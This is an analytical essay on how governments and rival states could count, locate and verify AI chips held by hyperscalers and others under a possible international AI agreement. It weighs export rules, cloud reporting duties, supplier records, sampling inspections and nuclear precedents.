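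Most of the smuggled chips appear to have come through smaller firms, so the hyperscalers' large share probably limited the problem. But chips could also be smuggled out of the hyperscalers' own stock. If Google scrapped 2% of its chips in a year, about 100,000 H100-equivalents would leave its data centers, and an outsider could not tell whether they had been destroyed. The draft's destruction certificates would solve this. Its notice rule would be a heavier burden, because it covers transfers within a country as well as exports, and cloud companies constantly replace and rearrange hardware.

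Inspectors would need much more information to monitor use than the companies normally produce. A cloud provider knows roughly how much computing each customer buys. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that high-level totals, such as the operations used to train a model or the split between training and inference, would not be enough. Under the MIRI draft, operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors would rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. Cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would provide further checks.

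Inspectors could also restrict what the machines can do. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so installing slower network cables would leave a data center able to run finished models but hardly able to train new ones. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. No cloud company accepts such conditions today, and five companies owning most of the chips does not make any of them more likely to volunteer.

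The last function is the ability to switch chips off. An owner can already do this, and a government can order a company under its authority to do it. Such an order is easier to carry out when there are few owners. A treaty between rivals can't rely on this, though, because the government that would give the order may be the one breaking the agreement.

Plan A would let either government halt the other's chips, using cruder switches until secure ones were ready. It would also place each side's newest data centers where the other could reach and destroy them. Under the MIRI draft, a council that decides by consensus could shut down chips remotely. The US and China would be its only initial members, so either could block the shutdown of its own chips, leaving the other to rely on sanctions or force. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly objects that Plan A is detailed on making compute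 visible but lacks procedures for making decisions. A switch that one government could use alone would avoid deadlock, but that government might be tempted to shut down its rival's commercial services during an unrelated dispute.

### Whether inspectors need the chips in one place

Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation might be unnecessary if inspectors had another way to monitor chips. They believe consolidation is the only feasible option for now, short of destroying the chips, because current hardware is not secure enough to monitor remotely.

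Verifying a chip's location is difficult because the owner has physical possession of the chip. A chip could report its location by signing messages with a secret key stored inside it, but an owner who extracted the key could send false reports from another machine while the real chip worked somewhere else. An owner can defeat location-reporting software even more simply, by declining to install it.

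It is uncertain how long this will remain true. In 2024, Aarne and colleagues estimated that protections able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, assuming the state faced serious consequences if caught. Scher and colleagues saw little progress over the following year and kept that estimate. Fitting the protections to existing chips might take another one to two years. Astral Codex Ten gives a shorter estimate of one to two years in total for Plan A's monitoring technology, but Friedman points out that the plan's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or behind schedule. On this evidence, inspectors would need physical access under any agreement signed soon.

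However, inspectors can sometimes get physical access to chips without anyone moving them, provided they know the address and have a right of entry. The number of addresses matters because inspectors are scarce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. At the same rate, the 99 large data centers in Epoch AI's database would need about 200 inspectors, or a few times that number if each group of buildings needed several teams. By contrast, even one million H100-equivalents would occupy 2,000 sites if they were split into small clusters of 500. That is nearly three times the roughly 700 declared facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors.

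The argument for moving chips is therefore sound for small clusters, but for large ones the hyperscalers have already done most of the necessary consolidation. Their data centers lack only a right of entry for inspectors, which a treaty would have to create because companies cannot be expected to offer it. Better remote monitoring would weaken the case for relocating chips but not for registering them, since even the estimate of one to two years for retrofitting chips assumes that somebody is already tracking them.

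### The surveillance objection

Some critics of Plan A object that a system for locating every AI chip would be a surveillance state. Scher and colleagues anticipate a similar objection to their draft, and concede that a government could abuse centralized AI infrastructure, monitored training and lists of researchers. They answer that the current course is more dangerous, since one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. They also suggest giving inspectors only narrow powers and sharing control among several countries. Their main argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence may arrive soon.

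Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a reply that does not depend on that belief, comparing Plan A's rules with American controls on drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies must register, secure their premises and accept inspections, which is a nuisance to doctors and patients but has not led to general surveillance. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent and increase the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile.

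Alexander also points out that the US government introduced comparable rules in January 2026 with little protest. Among other things, they require chipmakers to check who their customers and their customers' customers are. The precedent is limited because the rules accompanied permission to sell certain chips to China, but it does show that a government can place such duties on chip companies without much effect on the public.

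Ordinary consumers would notice little at first. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers working together, and no government could organize that in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, the plan's response might be to limit sales or redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

The comparison with drugs works less well for enforcement. Drug regulators can tolerate some leakage, because a stolen box of pills harms few people. A single large hidden cluster might defeat an AI agreement, so its enforcers would have reason to search much harder. One reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined immigration officers with a larger budget and orders to hunt for illegal data centers, and doubted that they would be careful about whom they raided. Another replied that officers could close a data center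 and send the staff home without detaining anyone. The first reader answered that the harm would come from giving such an agency more money and wider powers.

Commercial concentration weakens this objection for large sites but barely weakens it for small ones. Inspecting five wealthy companies is like regulating banks or nuclear plants. To find clusters of 16 to 100 chips, Scher and colleagues would use informers, sting operations and surveillance of the black market, which is much more like enforcing drug laws than regulating pharmacies.

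A treaty could avoid most of this by setting its limit at 1,000 H100-equivalents instead of 16. Under the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, that would exempt 99% of clusters but leave a third of the chips unmonitored. A single cluster just under the limit could also complete a prohibited training run in about 12 days.

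## What governments can learn from cloud companies

The third premise is that governments can get an accurate count of AI chips from the companies under their authority. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) gave an early and detailed version of this idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They argued that "compute providers", the firms that supply computing power for AI, could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do when they check their customers for money laundering.

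Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud companies: protecting AI models from theft, recording how much computing each customer uses, verifying who the customers are and what they are doing, and cutting off those who break the rules. Of these, record keeping is the most relevant to counting chips. However, the scheme was designed to oversee AI developers, and it focused on companies rather than buildings. A regulator with usage records could learn that a customer bought 50 million chip-hours last year without learning where the chips were. Verifying the stock of chips also requires the provider's inventory of its own machines.

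### What a provider knows without reading a customer's data

Providers already collect much of the relevant information for billing, maintenance and planning. According to Heim and colleagues, they have at least billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Yes | Two companies may both list chips that one rents from the other |
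| Sites | Yes | Chips in transit or storage may be missing |
| Electricity use | Usually | The landlord may hold the meter readings |
| Customer's identity | The name on the account | A reseller or shell company may hide the real user |
| Chips rented, and for how long | Yes | A customer can split work among several providers |
| Training or inference | Probably, from patterns of use | A customer may disguise the work |
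| Training data and safety tests | No | Only the customer's code and data would show them |

A bill alone is enough to calculate the maximum compute a customer could have used for a training run. If a customer rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips could have performed at most about 5.1 × 10^25 operations at 8-bit precision, running at full speed all month. If utilization was between 30% and 60%, the true figure lies between 1.5 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25. The provider can narrow this range by measuring how busy the chips were, without reading the customer's data.

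Telling training from inference is harder. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably develop ways to do it, but listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. For details such as what data went into a model, they looked to confidential computing, which needed more research. It uses secure hardware to let a customer prove a fact about a job without revealing the rest.

If a customer is an intermediary, the provider's records could also be accurate without identifying who actually uses the chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cite reports that users linked to China gained access to restricted chips through intermediaries in countries with permissive rules.

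### Companies that are their own customers

A company that uses its own chips has no outside customer, so it has no arm's-length record of their use. If Google's cloud business used half of the company's chips at the end of 2025, Google itself used the other 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta held another 2.3 million, mainly for its own products and research. Together that is 4.8 million, about 24% of the world total, not counting what Microsoft and Amazon use in-house.

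An outside customer is a useful check on a cloud provider's records because their interests conflict. The customer will complain if the bill is too high, and the provider will notice if it is too low, so the two would have to collude to falsify the record. When Google DeepMind uses Google's chips, Google is both provider and customer. It could label a training run as advertising work, and there would be no outside customer's records to check that against.

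Heim and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and wanted the same duties to cover internal use, so that an AI company could not escape them by failing to identify itself as a customer. Such a rule would create a record but not an independent party with a reason to correct it.

The gap matters much less for counting chips, because even Google and Meta depend on outside suppliers. Nvidia's invoices could confirm most of Meta's purchases, and Broadcom's shipments could confirm many of Google's. Premise 3 is therefore stronger for counting chips than for verifying how they are used.

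### American rules on clusters and customers

Governments need legal powers to obtain what companies know, unless the companies volunteer it. The table shows the status of the main American measures in the first week of December 2026, and whether the government would learn from them how many chips there are.

| Measure | Status | Chip counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster reports (proposed 2024) | Trump revoked the order behind them | Yes, for the largest US sites |
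| Customer identification (proposed 2024) | Not final when Biden's AI order ended | No |
| AI Diffusion rule (January 2025) | The Trump administration withdrew it | Exports only |
| Draft export thresholds (March 2026) | A draft, without legal force | Exports only |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | In force | Some chips abroad |
| Remote Access Security Act | The House passed it; a defense bill is due to include similar language | No |
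| Chip Security Act | Due to join the same defense bill | Possibly, for exports |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | No |

The United States came closest to a national register of AI chips under President Biden. His October 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of AI* required the Commerce Department to collect the location and total computing power of every cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. The order did not specify a numerical precision, so the threshold could mean about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit.

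In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports to carry this out, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal became final. The reports would have been valuable even though they covered sites large enough for outside researchers to find, because researchers can only estimate what an owner knows from its own purchases. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew periodically. A later administration could try to use the act for the same purpose if it is in force.

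Biden's order also covered know-your-customer rules, which require a provider to identify its customers and keep records of them. Cloud companies would have had to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers at the same scale, because a dangerous model could just as easily come from inside the country.

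Commerce proposed the customer rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when Biden's order ended. The basic duty to identify foreign customers came from an earlier order, which Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. Revoking Biden's order therefore left part of the legal basis for customer checks in place. But such an order places no duty on providers until Commerce issues a final rule. Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026 that cloud services still lacked a dedicated control regime.

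### Export rules

The government has gone further with exports, because it can attach conditions to a sale. The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have used cloud concentration as a policy tool. Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported that it sought to keep much of AI data center construction in the US and to route most foreign purchases through a few American cloud companies. Officials could then have questioned a short list of approved firms about chips abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

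In March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported on a draft replacement that they had seen. Its requirements grew with the size of the installation:

- Fewer than 1,000 chips could still need a license. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that prevented linking them into a larger cluster.
- Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government to the US government.
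- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also need visits from American export officials.
- For 200,000 or more, the buyer's country might have to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees.

The visits would have let officials compare paper records with actual machines. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent smuggling, but that its worldwide license requirements were too broad and might serve as leverage over allies. Commerce confirmed that it was debating new rules. The draft has no legal force unless Commerce adopts it.

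The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule depends more on who uses the chips and which country they are in. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around export limits by renting chips in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster says the rule took effect on November 19, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay.

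In practice, this is a know-your-customer rule, because an operator can comply only if it knows who owns its customers. The rule may also produce some chip counts. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction. When Microsoft expands a data center in Malaysia, for example, the Commerce Department should receive a report. Of the rules in force, this seems to be the closest to a register of the hyperscalers' chips, but it covers new shipments to five countries.

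American officials could also have counted chips on their way to China. Under the January 2026 rules for sales of Nvidia's H200, every chip had to pass through a testing laboratory in the US, partly so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Sellers had to check their customers and disclose any users who would connect remotely. Tang and Tran doubted that anyone could audit these promises once the chips were in China. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licenses, which makes the question somewhat less urgent.

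### The two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export-control law to cloud computing and address a gap in the November rule. Commerce can set conditions on a chip in Malaysia because someone exported it there, but a chip in Texas hasn't been exported, even if a customer in Shanghai is using it. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought that limits on overseas data centers were "quite doable" but that limits on domestic ones raised harder legal questions. The act would give officials a clearer basis for demanding customer records from American sites, but it isn't meant to create an inventory of chips.

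The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require, within a year of the Act becoming law, a way to check whether exported chips had gone to forbidden destinations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee approved in March, which lets Commerce choose from about four methods, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who is not writing as a lawyer, objects that periodic visits need not be random and that an owner with notice could move chips before the inspectors came. If Commerce chose audits, it could fix this by making them unannounced.

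Location signals would give the government less information than a count of chips. Nvidia's software can show which country some chips are in, and Tang and Tran report that early demonstrations of such methods were accurate to within a few hundred miles. That accuracy could expose a shipment from Singapore to China, but it might not show that chips had moved from a declared data center to a secret one in the next city. Nvidia's software also appeared to work only on the company's newer Blackwell chips.

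The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, that the company could track its chips, according to Foster, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia's later announcement, on November 30, supports his account. It said that neocloud customers outside the US would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

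Both measures are close to becoming law in some form. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three export bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The three include the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which has language against remote access by Chinese firms. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

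Even if all this passes, the Chip Security Act would require tracking only for chips in foreign countries. The five largest known data centers are all in the United States, so the American government may soon have better legal tools for locating 1,000 chips abroad than for locating a million in the United States.

### Reporting duties in Europe and China

Neither of the European Union's two sets of relevant rules produces a count of AI chips. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, even if it rents the chips from someone else. Heim and colleagues criticized both the proposed act and Biden's order for lacking practical ways to check compliance, such as random inspections.

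The EU's energy rules apply to much smaller facilities. Since 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to submit annual reports covering, among other things, their power, electricity use, water and floor area. At the density of the Stargate Abilene site, 500 kilowatts would run about 430 H100-equivalents, so the threshold is roughly a hundredth of the one in Biden's order. Inspectors could use the reports to locate data centers. But the reports do not identify the chips, so a building full of ordinary web servers could look much like an AI cluster. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, and a government could use that exemption to cheat.

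China's published rules for AI companies mostly concern models and content. For example, companies that offer generative AI to the public must file with the internet regulator. The government has other ways to learn about chips. Its industry ministry publishes national totals for computing power, so it evidently gathers figures from data centers. Tang and Tran also cite reports that Beijing approves imports of foreign chips selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also buys Chinese ones. These approvals would give officials a record of legal imports but not of smuggled chips.

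The Chinese government could probably compile a national count of AI compute, given its influence over the companies involved, but the US government might not believe the result.

### The White House accord

Trump has also sought voluntary commitments from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive came up with the idea and circulated the draft. The one-page text calls for four layers of safety controls and sets no penalties or deadlines. According to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the accord's voluntary safety rules include measures on cybersecurity and biosecurity.

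Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle did not, though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the executives agreed it. At the end of 2025, Google, Meta and the AI business that now belongs to SpaceX owned about 39% of the world's AI compute, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle owned just over a third. OpenAI's three main cloud providers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, did not sign.

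In December, the six companies agreed to a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
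| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these commitments concerns the number, location or ownership of chips. The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. An auditor who examines OpenAI's models would also have no obvious reason to count the machines in a Microsoft data center.

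The accord could still become useful for verification, because outside auditors would already be working with these companies. If the administration wanted to add chip counts, Nvidia would be the best place to start. Its sales records cover most of the world's AI compute, including chips that went to the three hyperscalers outside the accord.

### What a government could compile today

The American government could put together a rough inventory without any new law by asking each of the five hyperscalers for a list of its chips by type and site. If all five cooperated, the lists would cover about 71% of the world's AI compute, including chips the companies keep abroad. Adding CoreWeave and SpaceXAI would raise this to about 78%.

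Officials could then compare the lists with sales records from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The figures would differ even if everyone was honest, because chips are sold some time before they are put into use, so a usable inventory would need a separate entry for chips in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Export records could help confirm where chips sent abroad had gone, and satellite images could reveal a large site that a company had left out.

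In a voluntary inventory, a company could refuse, answer late or use its own definition of ownership. The smaller owners, who hold much of the rest, are too numerous to cover with a few phone calls. A dependable count would probably need a law that required every owner or operator above some size to report its chips and their serial numbers, set a common definition of ownership and penalized false statements. The government would also need authority to inspect sites inside the United States and to require notice when chips move. None of the export measures would create these requirements or powers for domestic data centers.

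### Trade secrets and privacy

Cloud companies have commercial reasons to resist such a law. A competitor who knew how many chips Amazon had at each site could estimate its costs and spare capacity, and a supplier could use the same figures in price negotiations. The usual answer is to keep the details confidential, and a regulator could do this while still publishing national totals. American law already makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorization. Some of the information is also no longer very secret, since Epoch AI publishes estimates for dozens of named sites. Confidentiality works well for a national inventory, but less well for a treaty under which foreign inspectors would see the details.

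An inventory of machines poses little risk to customers' privacy because it need not mention customers. The risk becomes serious when a government wants to know how people use the machines. Tang and Tran explain why monitoring tends to spread. Suppose a provider must report any job above a certain size. A customer could avoid the report by dividing the work among ten clusters, so the threshold would have to be about ten times lower to catch it. The provider might also have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of work across accounts to find the pieces. Most of the customers monitored more closely would be ordinary users, such as academic researchers and startups.

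Some members of Tang and Tran's working group replied that thresholds could remain narrow, because typical research and commercial jobs use far less computing than training a frontier model. Heim and colleagues similarly argued that regulators could learn a job's type and size from non-confidential information that providers mostly already have. These arguments are convincing as long as dangerous training runs remain enormous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold would have to fall by a factor of nine in two years to keep catching models with the same capabilities, and it would then cover many more legitimate customers.

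Strict rules could also drive customers away. Tang and Tran warn that intrusive checks give other countries a reason to build their own computing capacity and could move demand to providers outside the US. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their scheme's success depended on many countries adopting it. If only the US required reporting, the rule could gradually reduce the share of the world's chips that American companies can report.

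## Whether a rival state could believe the count

If Google gave the US Commerce Department a list of its AI chips, officials could compare the list with purchase records, question managers and prosecute anyone who had lied. The Chinese government could do none of this. It would receive a total from Washington and would have to consider that Washington and Google might have agreed to falsify it. The fourth premise is that other states can check such counts.

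A government may be able to see its own firms' chips, but international verification needs evidence that would expose a false count, even one that the firms and their government prepared together. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that states will try to prove their compliance while also looking for ways around the checks. Under that assumption, an audit by the US Commerce Department is of little use to the Chinese government.

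### Collusion between a government and its companies

Concentration should make it harder to falsify the count in some ways. A treaty could name the five hyperscalers, and inspectors would get to know their staff, sites and records. All five are listed companies with outside auditors, so a company that hid chips from inspectors would usually have to hide them from its shareholders too. 100,000 hidden H100s would have cost about $3.4 billion at the launch price. The largest sites are also visible from space, so a company would find it hard to leave one out of its declaration.

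However, published accounts give spending in dollars and combine chips with other equipment, and $3.4 billion is hard to spot in the budget of a company that spends tens of billions a year. A government can also relax the accounting rules. The US Securities Exchange Act, for example, exempts companies from its record-keeping duties on national security matters when they cooperate with a federal agency under a written order from the agency's head.

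The companies also have reasons to go along with a deception. They need government approval for exports, construction and power connections, and the government is a large customer. In 2022, the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Concentrated ownership makes any count easier to organize, including a false one. A government that wanted a false count would have to persuade only a handful of companies, whereas among several hundred independent owners, somebody would probably refuse or reveal the deception.

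*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that where the chips are matters more than who owns or uses them. Keeping chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must cooperate, and keeping them in fewer buildings reduces the number of places to guard. This argument weakens the case for relying on the hyperscalers' 71% share, because AI chips are much less concentrated by site than by owner.

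If inspectors found chips missing, they would have to work out whether the company had acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations themselves. Either should notice a problem before foreign inspectors do, so a government that stayed silent would come under suspicion.

### Matching declarations against shipments

One way to test an owner's declaration is to compare it with the chip suppliers' records. If Meta declares 500,000 Nvidia chips and Nvidia's invoices show 600,000, one of the two companies has made a mistake or is lying. The companies have opposing interests in the number on the invoice, as a cloud provider and its customer do.

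Both companies are American, though, and Washington could pressure both. Records from suppliers further up the chain are more convincing because those suppliers are in other countries. TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Beijing might not fully trust these companies either, since Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support, but each additional company and government would also have to join the fraud.

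This check would work less well on China's chips. Huawei designs AI chips in China and increasingly has them made there, so the American government could not rely on records from a supplier outside China to confirm how many exist. Nvidia's records would cover only legal sales to China.

A rival state cannot check Google's TPU count by comparing a seller's records with a buyer's, because Google designs the chips and owns nearly all of those made before 2026. Google produces both the record of how many TPUs it ordered and the record of how many it installed. At the end of 2025, this problem affected roughly 3.75 million H100-equivalents, nearly a fifth of the world total. Amazon's Trainium chips raise the same problem.

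Suppliers' records could fill much of the gap. Broadcom helps design TPUs and sells them to Google, so it has its own invoices, though it is also an American company. TSMC knows how many wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, it has processed for each design. A wafer count gives only a rough number of chips because some turn out defective, so TSMC's records of finished and packaged chips would be better evidence.

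Memory deliveries provide a separate count of chips. Suppose that each chip of a certain design carries eight stacks of memory and that Google declares one million of these chips. If the memory makers delivered 8.8 million stacks for that design, Google would have to explain the extra 800,000, which is enough for 100,000 chips. Some stacks would be spares and others would have failed during assembly, so a gap of a few percent would not prove that Google had undeclared chips.

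### Counting by serial number

Supplier records can show that a company received its chips, but not that it still has them. Inspectors would have to visit data centers to check. Under the low-tech method that Scher and Thiergart describe, each country registers its data centers and chips, and inspectors visit to look for a random sample of the chips. If visits are too infrequent to detect the removal of chips, cameras and guarded exits can do so between visits.

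Baker and colleagues would extend the checks to cover each chip from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would confirm the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at each stage, using identifiers that are hard to copy. Chips already in use would be harder to cover because nobody has tracked them from the factory, but inspectors might be able to reconstruct where many of them have been.

Inspectors need to check only a small share of the chips. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing, and inspectors ask to see *n* chips chosen at random from the register, the probability of finding at least one gap is

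1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips is missing, each check has a probability of 1 − f of finding its chip in place. If 1% are missing, the probability that 300 checks all find their chips is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

The total number of chips does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a register of five million chips as for one of 50,000. But 1% of five million is 50,000 chips, which may be far more than an agreement can tolerate. To find a smaller gap, inspectors need more checks, as these figures for a register of one million chips illustrate:

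| Chips missing | Share of register | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | about 60 | about 90 |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 300 | about 460 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

Concentrating chips in large sites helps most with inspections. Inspectors could feasibly make even 30,000 checks if the chips were in a few large buildings, but would spend most of their time traveling if the chips were spread across thousands of small ones.

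The calculation assumes that each check is independent, but an inspector in a hurry could easily violate that assumption. Nvidia sells racks of 72 chips. An inspector who checked every chip in four racks would have made 288 checks, but if the owner had removed whole racks, these would count as only four independent checks. The chance of finding a 1% gap would fall from about 95% to about 4%. Inspectors should therefore pick individual chips from the whole register, even though this means walking much further.

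Owners could also try to fool the inspectors by replacing missing chips with dummies. If inspectors recognized a dummy only half the time, they would need about 600 checks instead of 300. They could expose a dummy with a short timed calculation, but the owner would have to let them run software on its machines. Visits would also have to be unannounced, or the owner could bring the missing chips back in time.

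Honest mistakes cause a different problem because they can look like cheating. Suppose that 0.5% of the entries in a register are wrong because technicians have replaced broken chips without recording it. Then 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding at least one discrepancy even if nobody had cheated. A single discrepancy would mean very little, so inspectors would have to consider the number of discrepancies. In 3,000 checks they would expect about 15 from honest mistakes alone, but about 45 if another 1% of the chips had been diverted.

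An agreement would need a procedure for such cases, because it would soon collapse if inspectors treated every clerical error as a violation, while accepting every excuse would let a cheater pass off diverted chips as clerical errors. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster and partial penalties.

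### Chips that nobody declares

The sampling formula applies only to declared chips. A state with 1.1 million chips could declare one million and keep the other 100,000 in a secret data center. Every declared chip would be where it should be, so *f* would be zero, and the probability of finding a gap would also be zero even if inspectors checked all one million.

Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry in the burden of proof. A state can show that it has something by producing it, but it is much harder to show that it has nothing else. Their partial answer is that the supply of chips is finite, so the more of them a state accounts for, the fewer can be in secret projects. The calculation for one country is

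undeclared chips = made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared and verified

The hyperscalers held about 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a rival state knew their total purchases only to within 5%, it could not rule out that about 700,000 H100-equivalents were hidden, even after a perfect inspection of the declared sites. Precise supplier records are worth having mainly because they would reduce this uncertainty.

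Secret production would also make the calculation misleading. Harack and colleagues note that a country has limited money and expertise, so heavy investment in known factories leaves less for secret ones. Scher and Thiergart write that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so tracking new chips from the factory is realistic. They expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, few of which contain AI chips, and a state could hide a small cluster among ordinary computers.

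Satellites, which the inspected state does not control, can find some large undeclared sites, but they are much less useful for checking a count. Given the margin of error in Epoch AI's power estimates, a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents could easily appear to have anywhere from 360,000 to 700,000. Electricity meters are more precise, but their readings usually come from a utility that the inspected government regulates.

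People who work with the chips might reveal a secret site. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognize false statements. They also suggest regular meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to tell who had reported something. Rewards and anonymous reporting could also help. Inspectors would look for inconsistencies in interviews, because employees who had agreed on a lie might not all tell it convincingly.

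The sampling formula also roughly shows how secrecy depends on the number of people who know. If 300 people knew about a hidden cluster and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the secret would have about a 95% chance of coming out that year. A careful government might instead use 30 loyal people under close surveillance, and if each had a 0.1% chance of revealing it, the probability would be about 3%. Both sets of numbers are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

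Researchers disagree about how much to rely on evidence from staff. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues treat them as independent layers of verification but call their reliability unclear, partly because AI could reduce the number of people a secret project needs. Harack and colleagues would not make an agreement depend on either method. For counting chips, evidence from staff is probably most useful at large sites, because they need builders, electricians and delivery drivers as well as AI researchers.

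Intelligence agencies can look for secret sites without the other state's permission. But a government that announces their findings may reveal a spy or a method of surveillance, so it may prefer to say nothing. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma.

| Check | Who would have to join a fraud | Could it reveal an undeclared site? |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | The owner and its auditor, or the government | Rarely |
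| Suppliers' records | The owner and suppliers, perhaps in several countries | Yes, as an unexplained surplus of chips |
| Serial numbers at declared sites | The owner and site staff | No |
| Satellite images | Nobody, but the owner could disguise the site | Yes, if it is large |
| Electricity records | The utility or its regulator | Sometimes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Everyone who knows about the site | Yes |

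Several of these checks would have to work together, because a cheater can choose which one to face. Baker and colleagues point out that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest point. If inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing chips missing from a declared site but only a 20% chance of finding a secret site, a sensible cheater would build the secret site, and inspectors would have only about a 20% chance of catching the violation.

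### Nuclear and chemical precedents

Nuclear safeguards already combine companies' accounts with outside inspection. Under a standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), plant operators keep records of their nuclear material, and their government reports the figures to the agency. Inspectors test the reports by counting items, measuring samples and checking seals and cameras. A chip agreement could copy this arrangement, with hyperscalers in the operators' role.

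Chips would be easier to count than much nuclear material because they come in whole numbers and can have serial numbers. Uranium and plutonium are often in powder or liquid form, so measurement errors leave small unexplained differences even when nothing has been diverted. But chips moved out of a building leave behind nothing like the traces of nuclear work, which inspectors can pick up with a cotton swab long afterwards.

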